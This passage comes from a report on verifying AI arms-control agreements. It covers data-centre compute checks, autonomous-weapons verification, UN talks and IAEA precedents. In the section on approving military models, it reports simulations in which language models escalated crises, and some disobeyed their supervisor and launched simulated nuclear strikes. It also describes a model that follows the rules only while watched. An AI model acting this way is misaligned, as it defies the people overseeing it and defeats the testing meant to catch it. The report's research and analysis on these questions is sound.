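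In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that rules on data-centre computing could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. Nothing in the later designs contradicts either judgement. The five-year estimate depends on the effort being serious, however, and Baker and colleagues found only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of verification devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for such hardware more generally. These sums are small compared with the $120 billion it would cost to replace 4 million chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that in July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. It argues that neither the US nor China could rely on such a pace without verification.

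Ansari's timetable doesn't necessarily conflict with the five-year estimate, because the scheme proposed by Harack and colleagues doesn't depend on new chip features. But if existing confidential computing proved too weak, an army would have to rely on the network equipment alone, instead of the two systems Harack and colleagues wanted.

### The US-Chinese paper and the case for doubt

Rival states are unlikely to trust equipment that only one of them designed. In November 2026 a group of Chinese and Western experts addressed this problem, among others, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper discusses how the two countries could turn general aims into checkable claims, and how they could develop the means of checking in a way that both would trust. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The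 military training run above would need something of each, since it involves inspectors, cryptographic commitments and a neutral data centre.

Shih and colleagues present verification as a way to widen the scope for cooperation on cross-border risks, in preparation for more capable systems. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry.

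Three months earlier, Daley (2026) had argued in *Proving the Negative* against expecting much from this work. The paper considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain size, and argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. It starts from Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff and adds that the treaty's domestic opponents can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. AI makes this harder, because software that is better at finding violations in a set of records is also better at extracting other secrets from them.

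The neutral data centre only partly answers this argument. The rival's software could analyse the records there however it liked, but could send out only a few bits. The argument applies more strongly to information gathered outside that building. Inspectors see the layout of the inspected data centre, sensors record its power use, and declarations show how many chips the army has. A rival could study this information for years with steadily improving software.

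Daley also questions whether both sides would want the treaty. Early warning is valuable to a state that is behind or expects any lead to be short. A state that thinks it can win a lasting advantage has little reason to give warning, and no inspection method will change that. Coe and Vaynman's model similarly assumes a surplus that both sides could share.

Even willing states have to agree on how much doubt they can tolerate. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. States could have the same argument over the number of checks on a military training run, with an army offering 300, for example, and its rival demanding 2,600.

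The two governments signed a treaty later that year, but it left out underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspection. An equivalent AI treaty would cover commercial data centres and leave out military ones. It would be much easier to verify, but either state could move a forbidden training run to an army base. To close that gap without opening the bases' records, the treaty could limit how many chips each military owned. Inspectors would still have to count the chips and look for hidden ones, but would not need to see any of the data.

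## Weapons that carry their own AI

A limit on the chips in an army's data centres would not cover the chips inside its drones, missiles and vehicles. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft from a UN group of government experts, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in. The weapon still counts as autonomous if a person set the kind of target beforehand. Countries are already developing and using such weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

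If two rival states agree that a person must choose every target, each army has to convince the other that its weapons don't choose targets themselves. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and expect it to be only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They think the same effort could make rules on data centres verifiable.

### Why the data-centre methods do not carry over

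Inspectors at a data centre can put a meter on the power supply and a recording device on every outgoing cable, but an army with 10,000 drones spreads them across hangars, trucks and front-line positions. A drone in flight works from its own camera and may never send the pictures anywhere, so inspectors may have no transmissions to record. The sealed containers suggested for secret military computers would have to send regular messages, which a drone can't do while the enemy is jamming its signal.

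Inspecting a weapon also reveals more that an enemy can use. Harack and colleagues point out that an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures. A rival that learned a drone's radio frequencies would know which ones to jam. With a copy of the model, it could search for a paint pattern that caused the model to misclassify its tanks as buses.

An army can change a weapon's software after an inspection, so even a thorough inspection may soon be out of date. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that making a human-operated weapon fully autonomous could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch". The army could also switch back before an inspection. If that takes ten minutes and inspectors need an hour to get from the gate of a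 base to the hangar, they will find only compliant drones, however many they check. The Soviet Union could not have turned a permitted missile into a banned one that quickly.

### Four things an army could try to prove

Harack and colleagues consider four approaches to verifying rules on these weapons.

| What the army tries to prove | What the verifier sees | What may leak | How mature it is |
|---|---|---|---|
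| The AI cannot reach certain functions, such as firing | The hardware design, and the devices themselves | Much of the weapon's design | Technically possible, but states would probably refuse |
| The hardware is too weak for autonomy | Computing power, memory, internal bandwidth or power supply | Limits on performance that an enemy could exploit | Technically possible, but states might refuse |
| An approved model is the one installed | A fingerprint of the model | Little if the hardware is secure, the whole model if it isn't | Speculative, and several years away at best |
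| Past use followed the rules | Logs, released after the event | Operations, staff and equipment, if people read the logs | Logging needs no new technology, but checking logs without exposing them does |

To prevent the AI from firing the weapon, engineers could connect the firing circuit only to a radio receiver, with no path from the chip that runs the model. A neutral party would study the design and then inspect the drones themselves, since one correctly wired drone doesn't prove that the others are wired the same way. If the army later added a wire between the chip and the firing circuit, its rival might learn of it from another inspection, a whistleblower, a spy or a captured drone.

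The army could get around this check without altering the drone, by having a computer on the ground send the order to fire. But the drone would have to stay in contact with that computer, which would limit its range and expose it to jamming unless it trailed a fibre-optic cable. The rule would still restrict the weapon, though less than intended.

Showing that a weapon's hardware is too weak for full autonomy avoids any argument about wiring or software, but a lasting limit on computing power is hard to choose. Suppose full autonomy needs eight times the computing power that a drone carries, and better software halves that requirement every year. After three years, the same drone would be capable of full autonomy without any change to its hardware. A strict limit might also rule out navigation or obstacle avoidance, which the treaty may have no reason to forbid. Harack and colleagues note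 that diplomats have in any case moved away from technical definitions of autonomy, towards asking whether a weapon stays under a responsible chain of human command.

To prove which model a drone carries, an army could load the model in a facility that both states had inspected. The drone would encrypt the model with a key that only it held, and the rival would receive a fingerprint of the encrypted model. An inspector could later check the drone, perhaps even its wreckage, against the fingerprint without being able to read the model. Harack and colleagues consider this the least speculative method, but they know of no suitable hardware or facility and are unsure that anyone can build them.

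Updates would make such a scheme expensive. If an army updated 10,000 drones once a month, the shared facility would have to process about 330 a day. The army could instead use chips that permanently tied one model to one device, but then it could not update the drones when the enemy changed its tactics. A treaty on a few hundred long-range missiles would be easier to manage than one on cheap drones. The fingerprint also would not reveal a second chip hidden elsewhere in the weapon.

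Harack and colleagues also consider chips that enforce rules during use, much as consumer satellite-navigation receivers shut down above certain speeds or altitudes so that nobody can use them to guide missiles. An army is unlikely to accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. It would also hold the chip, and could study the rules on it to find a way around them.

### Approving a model means predicting what it will do

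Proving that a weapon contains the approved model is useful only if there were good grounds for approving it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that arms control has no method for detecting an AI system's harmful behaviour before it happens. It cites experiments by Rivera and colleagues (2024), who had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Xu and colleagues (2025) had similar results with 12 newer models. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

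These were general-purpose models playing a role, and developers have since replaced them. The results can't be used to estimate how often a drone's much narrower targeting software would attack the wrong vehicle. They do support the more limited claim that testers had to run the models to discover the behaviour, because they could not find it by inspecting the weights. Anthropic gave a related reason when it refused to let Claude power fully autonomous weapons, saying that current models were not dependable enough.

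A model might also follow the rules only while someone is watching. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a command system that follows every protocol, with valid logs and confirmations from an ally, while its internal reasoning moves towards a pre-emptive strike. The article compares this to malware that stays inactive until it has left the test environment. Inspectors who compared the logs with the rules would find nothing wrong.

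Nuclear inspectors never had to predict how a weapon would be used. At Votkinsk, they had to establish which missile was in the canister. An AI treaty could likewise regulate something visible. Gubrud and Altmann thought that a ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be straightforward to verify, since most such vehicles have no room for one. But that would also ban remotely piloted drones, which many armies now depend on. A treaty that allowed these drones but banned one way of using them would be harder to verify.

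*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* proposes research on verification tools that several countries could trust. According to Help Net Security, it suggests starting by monitoring the computing power that states use for military AI. That might reveal a large training programme, but probably not a change to a drone's software. The paper acknowledges that it may be too early for AI arms control, and points to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

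### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann wrote their proposal for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want limits on military robots. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software had no autonomous option, and thought that states would find the attempt far too intrusive. They proposed that armies keep their remotely controlled weapons but be able to show afterwards that a person had ordered each attack. It would work as follows:

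1. The operator's console records the video and data on the screen, the commands, and a view of the operator's hands on the controls. It also records codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps from physical keys without which the weapon won't work.
2. The army keeps the part of the recording just before and during the order to attack.
3. A "glass box" in the console, so called because its hardware and software are open to everyone, computes a hash of that recording, which serves as a cryptographic commitment to it. The box stores the hash with the time of the order, and the two together form a "use of force identifier".
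4. The console sends the identifier to a similar box on the weapon, which has separately recorded when the weapon fired.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, check that the boxes work, and copy the identifiers.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect an illegal attack, the organisation asks the army for the recording and compares it with the hash. The order must have come before the shot.

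The inspectors would hold no video, but each identifier in their database includes a time. A rival who stole the database could count an army's attacks hour by hour and see when an offensive began, so Gubrud and Altmann were too optimistic when they wrote that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". For schemes of this type, Harack and colleagues suggest that an army could release its commitments in daily or weekly bundles, combined so that they don't reveal how many devices it has. The exact times could stay inside the sealed recordings until investigators needed them.

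Short recordings would be easy to store. One minute of two video streams, at 10 megabits per second each, takes up 150 megabytes, so recordings of 1,000 attacks would fit on an ordinary drive. A full recording of a month-long patrol would take up about 6.5 terabytes, and Harack and colleagues doubt that weapons on very long missions could store everything.

It is harder to verify that the record was accurate when it was made. If software chose the target and an operator pressed the button a second before the weapon fired, the record would still look perfect. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. They would require the commander to have enough information to judge each target without relying on the machine's assessment. A large set of records might show that this wasn't happening. For example, an operator who approved 600 targets in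 an eight-hour shift would have spent an average of 48 seconds on each.

War would also leave gaps in the evidence. The console sends its identifier to the weapon immediately after the attack, so jamming could stop it from arriving. Even an honest army would then have incomplete records, so a dishonest one could blame jamming for its missing records. A drone that destroys itself on impact also destroys its box, and a weapon that the army never registered has no box.

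Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that records, routine inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating. In the 2013 paper, they add that powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing, which is difficult to hide. This seems right for a new type of swarm that must coordinate without operators. It is less reassuring for a drone that already finds and tracks targets legally and waits for approval to attack, because the army can openly test nearly all the software that a banned version would use.

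An attack can be unlawful even if records show that a person ordered it. The law of war forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and a drone's sensors don't record what advantage its commander expected. Harack and colleagues think it would be extremely hard to write a program that could apply such legal tests to the logs in private. Human assessors could apply them, but they would learn about the army's operations, people and equipment. Waiting several years before opening the records would make them less sensitive and might still deter some abuses, but a rival may not trust an army that can delay its proof for so long.

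### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to agree on the elements of a possible "instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, told Reuters in March 2026 that if states waited, they would be "overtaken by technological developments" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

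The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The Dutch foreign minister said that 128 states had taken part in the agreement. In the United Nations' transcript of a meeting later that month, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report understated the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

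More than 70 countries wanted to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the middle of the convention's review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the conference ended without a mandate to negotiate one because the United States and Russia opposed the mandate, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Both had argued that existing law was enough.

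A treaty based on the experts' work might not have provided for verification anyway. Under the December 2025 draft, states should review whether their weapons are lawful, test them, and have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents. The draft also encourages states to exchange practices voluntarily, as far as national security and commercial secrecy allow. It has no provision for a state or an international body to check another state's compliance. The group changed the text before adopting it, but the summary of the final version by in den Bosch does not mention verification either.

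Under the draft, a state should review a weapon again if a change, such as a software update, significantly affects how the weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. The state should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, for example by learning during a mission. These precautions are sensible, but the state itself decides which changes are significant, and a rival would not know that an update had taken place.

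States also disagree about what human control means. Russia told the September meeting that each state should decide the specific forms and methods of control. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Inspectors could not apply a common rule if each state defined control for itself.

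In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends firmer limits: banning autonomous weapons that target people directly, and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. Such rules would be somewhat easier to check from outside, since investigators can often tell what a drone hit. To prove a violation, though, investigators would still have to show that no operator chose the target.

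### Reviews that each state conducts on itself

For now, states mostly check their own weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. A government's own lawyers and engineers can do this with full access to the design, without exposing anything to an enemy. Boulanin points out in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that assessing autonomous systems takes considerable technical skill and money, which gives states a reason to cooperate. They could compare test methods without revealing which weapons had passed. This would improve the reviews of honest states but would not show a rival that any state had acted on the results.

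The American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Gubrud and Altmann criticised the 2012 version for relying on an operator's "selection" of targets without making clear what that involved. An operator might have to move a cursor onto a particular vehicle, or only say "go" when the machine presented a single group of targets. Either could count as selection, although the operator contributes much more in the first case.

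A public directive shows other countries what the Pentagon expects of its staff, and American officials can use it to stop a badly designed weapon. But the Pentagon interprets the directive and can rewrite it. Harack and colleagues write that states generally apply their own interpretations of the rules to their own weapons, and that outsiders see very little of how they do it.

### American and Chinese pledges on human control

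The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have made promises to each other about human control. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". After President Trump met Xi in September 2026, China's account of the meeting said that AI must stay under human control. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the dialogue and incident channel agreed at that meeting include no way to verify or enforce them, and treats them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

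The latest pledge is also the vaguest. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Without a text, the two governments could disagree about what they had promised, as well as about who had broken the promise.

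Rivals would have trouble identifying a breach of either pledge. Nuclear launch decisions take place inside a closed command system, so a rival would see nothing unusual unless a spy obtained a plan for automatic launch or noticed an exercise in which orders went out faster than anyone could have read the warning. A leader might also approve a launch after AI had filtered all the warnings and drafted all the options. The decision would formally be human, but the leader would know only what the software had presented.

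Drones could provide better evidence. If a group of drones had no cables and jammers cut every radio link to them, but they kept finding and attacking vehicles that had moved since launch, that would be strong evidence that no operator was choosing the targets. Such attacks would violate the rule that Gubrud and Altmann proposed. They might not violate the understanding that Bessent described, because a person had decided to launch the drones and was therefore "involved".

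### Whether an unchecked rule restrains anyone

Some rules of war work without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann list bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers. States regularly respect these bans, although none has compliance measures. Non-governmental organisations run a monitoring project that has become, in practice, the verification system for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. A shared rule against autonomous attacks could make generals reluctant to buy such weapons and give other governments a standard to cite when someone used them.

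These precedents concern weapons that armies could easily do without, so cheating would gain them little. In the earlier toy calculation, cutting the gain from cheating from 4 to 0.1 lowers the required chance of detection from 80 to 9 per cent. Autonomy may be worth far more than a forbidden bullet, because a drone that needs no radio link can keep fighting when the enemy jams radio signals. Breaches of the older rules also leave physical evidence, such as a bullet in a body or a soldier's damaged eyes, but a crater looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

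Sceptics can therefore argue that an unverified rule would bind only the states that honestly followed it. An army that kept its operators would depend on a radio link that its enemy could jam, so a rival that secretly dropped them would have the advantage. The National Institute for Public Policy complains that Washington keeps observing agreements after its opponents have stopped. That complaint would be especially strong here, since Washington might not find out that they had stopped. Gubrud and Altmann, who favour a ban, saw a significant risk that states would secretly prepare autonomous options for weapons officially under human control.

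A pledge is probably more likely to hold without verification if a state would want to keep it even if its rival cheated. Any government has its own reasons not to let software start a nuclear war, and learning that a rival had taken that risk would not make the risk more attractive. But an army that suspects its enemy of using autonomous drones has more reason to build its own, and neither side can yet prove to the other that it isn't using them.

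## Whether to design verification for the most sensitive systems first

Researchers who want AI treaties to be verifiable have to decide whose secrets to design for. If they start with companies, they may produce methods that no army would accept. If they start with armies and intelligence agencies, they may spend years on equipment that a company's auditor doesn't need. Harack and colleagues start with armies and intelligence agencies, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

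1. Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and future treaties may have to cover that work.
2. Very few methods can check secret work without revealing information that has nothing to do with the treaty.
3. A method that satisfies such secretive institutions can probably protect commercial and personal information too, in most cases.
4. Research should therefore assume the most sensitive case.

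They also make four pessimistic assumptions, and intend their proposals to work even if all four come true:

- Developers can split a training run between many data centres with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms may quickly get far more capability out of the same chips.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, involving personal, corporate and state secrets.
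- Treaties may have to apply detailed rules even to those uses.

The assumptions about secret uses and detailed rules relate to sensitivity because together they create the tradeoff between transparency and security. The assumptions about split training and better algorithms would make verification harder even if nobody had secrets, because inspectors would have to watch more sites, including small ones.

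### What carries over from armies to companies

A verification method that protects military secrets should also protect commercial ones. The scheme for verifying a secret training run has the neutral data centre release only test results, so it would protect a retailer's model just as well as an army's. The retailer also has less to lose from a leak and usually faces weaker spies.

Designing verification for the most sensitive systems first does not mean that commercial operators, such as retailers, should have to pay for it. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI data centres, 50 of them secret, and that an audit costs 1 unit per site while the special equipment for verifying secret sites costs 20. Equipping every site would cost 20,000 units, while equipping only the secret sites and auditing the rest would cost 1,950.

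Saving money by using only audits at commercial sites is safer under domestic law than under a treaty. A regulator can usually assume that the government isn't helping a company cheat, but a rival state can't assume this. If commercial sites had only audits, an army could rent a company's chips for forbidden training. A treaty might therefore need the expensive equipment at every commercial site large enough to be useful to an army.

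Some methods that fail at secret sites work well in companies. Harack and colleagues keep interviews and whistleblower schemes as a supplement, but see severe limits to them when the stakes are high, because a state can staff a project with loyal people and keep witnesses away from the interviewers. A company has less control over its engineers, who can resign and join a competitor. A funder who paid only for methods that armies could rely on would therefore neglect some of the cheapest ways to check companies.

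Systems with few secrets can be harder to check for other reasons. In 2025 the largest models took tens of thousands of advanced chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create, but anyone who downloads an open model can make small changes to it on consumer hardware for a few thousand dollars. That person may have no secrets worth protecting, but inspectors would have to find the person first, and recording devices in large data centres would not help. A commercial chatbot that searches the web would also be harder to monitor than a classified training site with few outside connections.

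### Trade secrets and the ban on biological weapons

Commercial secrets may hinder verification more than military ones. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 lacks a verification protocol partly because of fears that one would expose the biotechnology industry's trade secrets.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps explain why industry mattered so much. It classifies military technologies partly by "integration", or how widely armies and the civilian economy use them. The more uses a technology has, the more unrelated secrets an inspector is likely to come across. Biological weapons have a narrow military role, but many civilian industries depend on biotechnology. Even with a perfect inspection for military laboratories, researchers would still have had to satisfy the drug companies, which had many more sites and did work that could look the same whether its purpose was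 medical or military.

Besides commercial secrecy, another obstacle was that the great powers doubted secret violations would seriously threaten them, according to Harack and colleagues. Governments have little reason to overrule their own industries if they don't think cheating by other countries is dangerous. President Nixon reportedly said "We'll never use the damn germs", and added that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

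The chemical industry also had trade secrets, and it pressed for limits on inspections while the Chemical Weapons Convention was being negotiated. The 1993 convention still included intrusive inspections. Harack and colleagues note that states had refused to agree to the convention until they solved verification, which took decades. Concern for trade secrets can therefore shape an inspection system without preventing one, at least when governments care enough about the weapon. AI companies would probably press for similar limits, so researchers who design only for armies may face the companies' objections late.

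### The case for regulating civilian AI first

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) recommended a different starting point. They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the regulation met a minimum standard. Other countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from an uncertified country, and might also refuse to sell it chips.

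Aviation already works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls short of international standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Any country that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets has to meet at least some of those standards.

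Trager and colleagues gave three reasons to begin with civilian AI. Companies were doing most of the advanced work. In 2022 American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the US government invested about $3 billion. Several countries were already discussing domestic rules, which an international body could build on. And arms control is slow and often fails, so they thought the regulation of companies should not wait for it.

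The plan requires little of the people most likely to block a treaty, since military leaders don't have to admit foreign inspectors. The national regulator deals with the companies and the international organisation mainly examines the regulator, so the companies' secrets can stay in the country. Trager and colleagues still warned that some states might try to use the organisation to obtain a leading laboratory's technology. Enforcement is also simpler than under most treaties, because each country can apply the import ban through its own law without waiting for the others to agree on a punishment.

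A trade ban would have little direct effect on an army, because armies don't sell their AI abroad. The certificate also depends on the word of a national regulator. A rival state may suspect that regulator of protecting its own country's most important companies, just as the rival may distrust another state's intelligence overseers.

A government need not choose strictly between starting with armies and starting with companies, because it could regulate companies now and fund research on verifying secret sites at the same time. The two studies share their first two authors, Robert Trager and Ben Harack, but address different questions. The 2023 paper is about which agreement states can reach soonest, and it calls military AI an urgent problem that states should tackle in parallel. The 2025 study is about what researchers should assume. Since the methods for secret sites will take longest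 to develop, there is a good case for starting on them before any treaty depends on them.

### Where civilian AI ends

A civilian-only agreement needs a definition of civilian AI. Trager and colleagues count all AI as civilian except what is "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. They also write that the distinction depends on the context in which the technology is used. The Claude models that the Pentagon ran on classified networks were civilian under the first test, because a company built them, but military under the second, because officers used them to plan operations.

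Civilian AI became the priority because companies lead the field. Their lead has also made civilian and military AI harder to tell apart, because armies buy from these companies and the most capable military model may be a commercial one with different settings.

Vaynman and Volpe offer a way to judge how serious the problem is. Alongside integration, they ask how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They consider its physical characteristics, how people develop it, where they deploy it and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. A general-purpose model does badly on nearly all of these:

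- **Physical characteristics:** The military and civilian versions are files of the same kind, running on the same kinds of chip.
- **Development:** They can share all of their initial training and differ only in later fine-tuning.
- **Deployment:** A classified network is separate from a public service, but outsiders can't see which model runs on it.
- **Conversion:** An army can copy a finished model onto its own computers in hours.

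When a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need more access to catch violations. When the technology is also embedded across the military and the civilian economy, that access exposes more secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control. They studied 24 military technologies, some of them in more than one period, and placed five in the dead zone: biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found covering any of the five was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. They expect AI to join this group.

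The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons show how the dead zone works. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock with it to sabotage it. In 1978 the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American space shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that it would never use the shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal information whose disclosure would create "an unacceptable risk".

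The forecast for AI warrants some caution. Vaynman and Volpe studied only weapons and the vehicles that carry them, leaving out technologies that merely improve other weapons. They describe AI as an "enabling technology", so their prediction extends the theory to a kind of technology they had excluded from the test. Their evidence on motor vehicles also seems weak, because they record no attempt at negotiation that could have failed.

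Harack and colleagues object that Vaynman and Volpe did not examine methods that protect privacy, such as tests inside a neutral data centre. These could let inspectors examine a model closely without learning much else, which would reduce the harm from integration. They would not show whether a model was civilian or military, but that matters only if the treaty treats the two differently. If every large training run has to exclude instructions for biological weapons, inspectors can apply the same test to each one without asking who will use the model. A treaty that exempted military AI would be easier to negotiate but harder to verify, because inspectors would have to ask who will use each model.

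States could also try to make military AI easier to recognise. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch facilities for missiles and for space flight. By the early 1970s it kept its long-range missiles in hardened silos and launched its spacecraft from well-known sites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that this change helped make the later missile agreements possible, apart from any improvement in satellites. Armies could keep their AI in separate, declared data centres. That would identify the buildings but not the models inside them, and it would tell an enemy which buildings to attack.

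Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. For example, a treaty could forbid using AI to attack hospitals' computers, and no inspector would need to see a model. But other states could respond only after the damage was done, and they would first have to work out who had attacked and whether AI was used.

### The exemption for submarine reactors

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a military exemption for half a century. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they are not using nuclear material to make weapons. These checks are known as safeguards. But the treaty allows some other military uses, such as powering a submarine with a nuclear reactor.

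Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, deals with such uses. A country that wants to fuel a submarine can take the material out of ordinary safeguards if it does the following:

1. It tells the IAEA about the activity and promises not to use the material for nuclear explosives.
2. It agrees with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
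3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material.
4. It puts the material back under safeguards when it returns to peaceful use.

The arrangement must not require the IAEA to approve the military activity or to learn classified information about it. That protects the submarine's secrets but makes the agency's job difficult. American and British submarine reactors use highly enriched uranium, which could also be used in a bomb. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA in Nuclear Submarine Negotiations* (2022) notes that these submarines can spend long periods at sea, when no inspector can visit them.

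Two countries are now trying to turn these conditions into working procedures. Since 2022, Brazil has held regular talks with the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine agency under a similar clause in its own agreement. It wants "Special Procedures" that would protect sensitive technology while assuring the IAEA that nobody had diverted the fuel. Its submarine will use low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment to be suitable for a bomb.

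Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight nuclear-powered ones under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. It formally asked the IAEA for negotiations in March 2023, according to an agency statement republished by Security & Defence PLuS (2024). The negotiations were still going on more than three years later, in June 2026. *Agenda item 11* (Australian Embassy, Vienna, 2026), the three partners' statement to the IAEA's board that month, describes discussions about how to account for the nuclear material and inspect the new sites. The partners say the IAEA will be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared material, misused declared facilities or carried out undeclared nuclear activities.

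Under the partners' agreement, described in another statement from the Australian Embassy, Vienna, Britain and the United States can transfer nuclear material to Australia only after Australia has its arrangement with the IAEA. This is a useful precaution because the exemption can't begin before the parties have settled how to check it. Even so, the plan remains contentious. The June statement complained that China kept putting an unnecessary item on the board's agenda, and in September Britain again had to reply on the partners' behalf, as the title of the UK Foreign Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) indicates.

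InDepthNews warns that the Australian and Brazilian programmes could encourage South Korea and Japan to seek the same treatment. South Korea already has plans for nuclear submarines, and in November 2026 the IAEA's director general welcomed its commitment to non-proliferation, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026).

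This history gives some support to both strategies. The exemption let the IAEA build a system of civilian inspections without first solving the problem of submarines, and some countries might have refused to join without the exemption. But when countries finally wanted to use it, negotiators had no completed arrangement to copy and had to work out the details while governments were already planning the submarines.

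An AI exemption would be harder to contain than the one in paragraph 14. Uranium for a submarine comes from a stock that inspectors have already measured, so they know how much is exempt. An army can copy a commercial model without reducing any stock that inspectors could measure. Chips are more like uranium because inspectors can count them. A treaty could let a state with 100,000 declared chips withdraw 5,000 for secret military work, and its rival would at least know that 95 per cent of the declared chips were still under inspection.

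Such a limited exemption could be tolerable in a treaty on the size of training runs but disastrous in one on weapons knowledge. With 5,000 chips, an army could not secretly train a model that needed 50,000 for the same length of time. But it could copy a model that had passed every test and fine-tune it on instructions for making a pathogen, which might take only a few chips.

### From commercial pilots to secret sites

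Governments could also start with companies and extend the checks to more sensitive systems as the methods improve. The methods that are easiest to start with may not take them far. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examined 24 of the agency's tools and discussed three in detail:

| IAEA tool | Possible use for AI | How feasible it is now | Use at a secret military site |
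|---|---|---|---|
| Database of public information | Collect news, research papers, patents and shipping records | High, since it needs nobody's permission | Small, because armies publish little about such sites |
| Voluntary reporting | Companies publish incidents and more of their test results | Medium, since companies must agree | Small, because the army chooses what to report |
| Inventory of nuclear material | Operators list their chips and other hardware in confidence | Low, since it needs a body with the power to demand it | Large, if inspectors can check the list |

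The feasibility ratings are Krawec's, but the last column is a judgement about secret sites, which the paper doesn't rate. The two tools that researchers and companies could adopt soonest depend on openness, so they would be least useful at secret sites. The hardware inventory would matter most in a treaty, but nobody yet has the authority to demand it internationally.

A better path would use the same equipment at every stage and change only the prover and the verifier:

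1. Companies volunteer their data centres, and independent engineers run the checks.
2. Civilian government agencies do the same with unclassified systems.
3. An army installs the equipment at a classified site, where cleared officials of its own country operate it.
4. An ally's inspectors take over from those officials.
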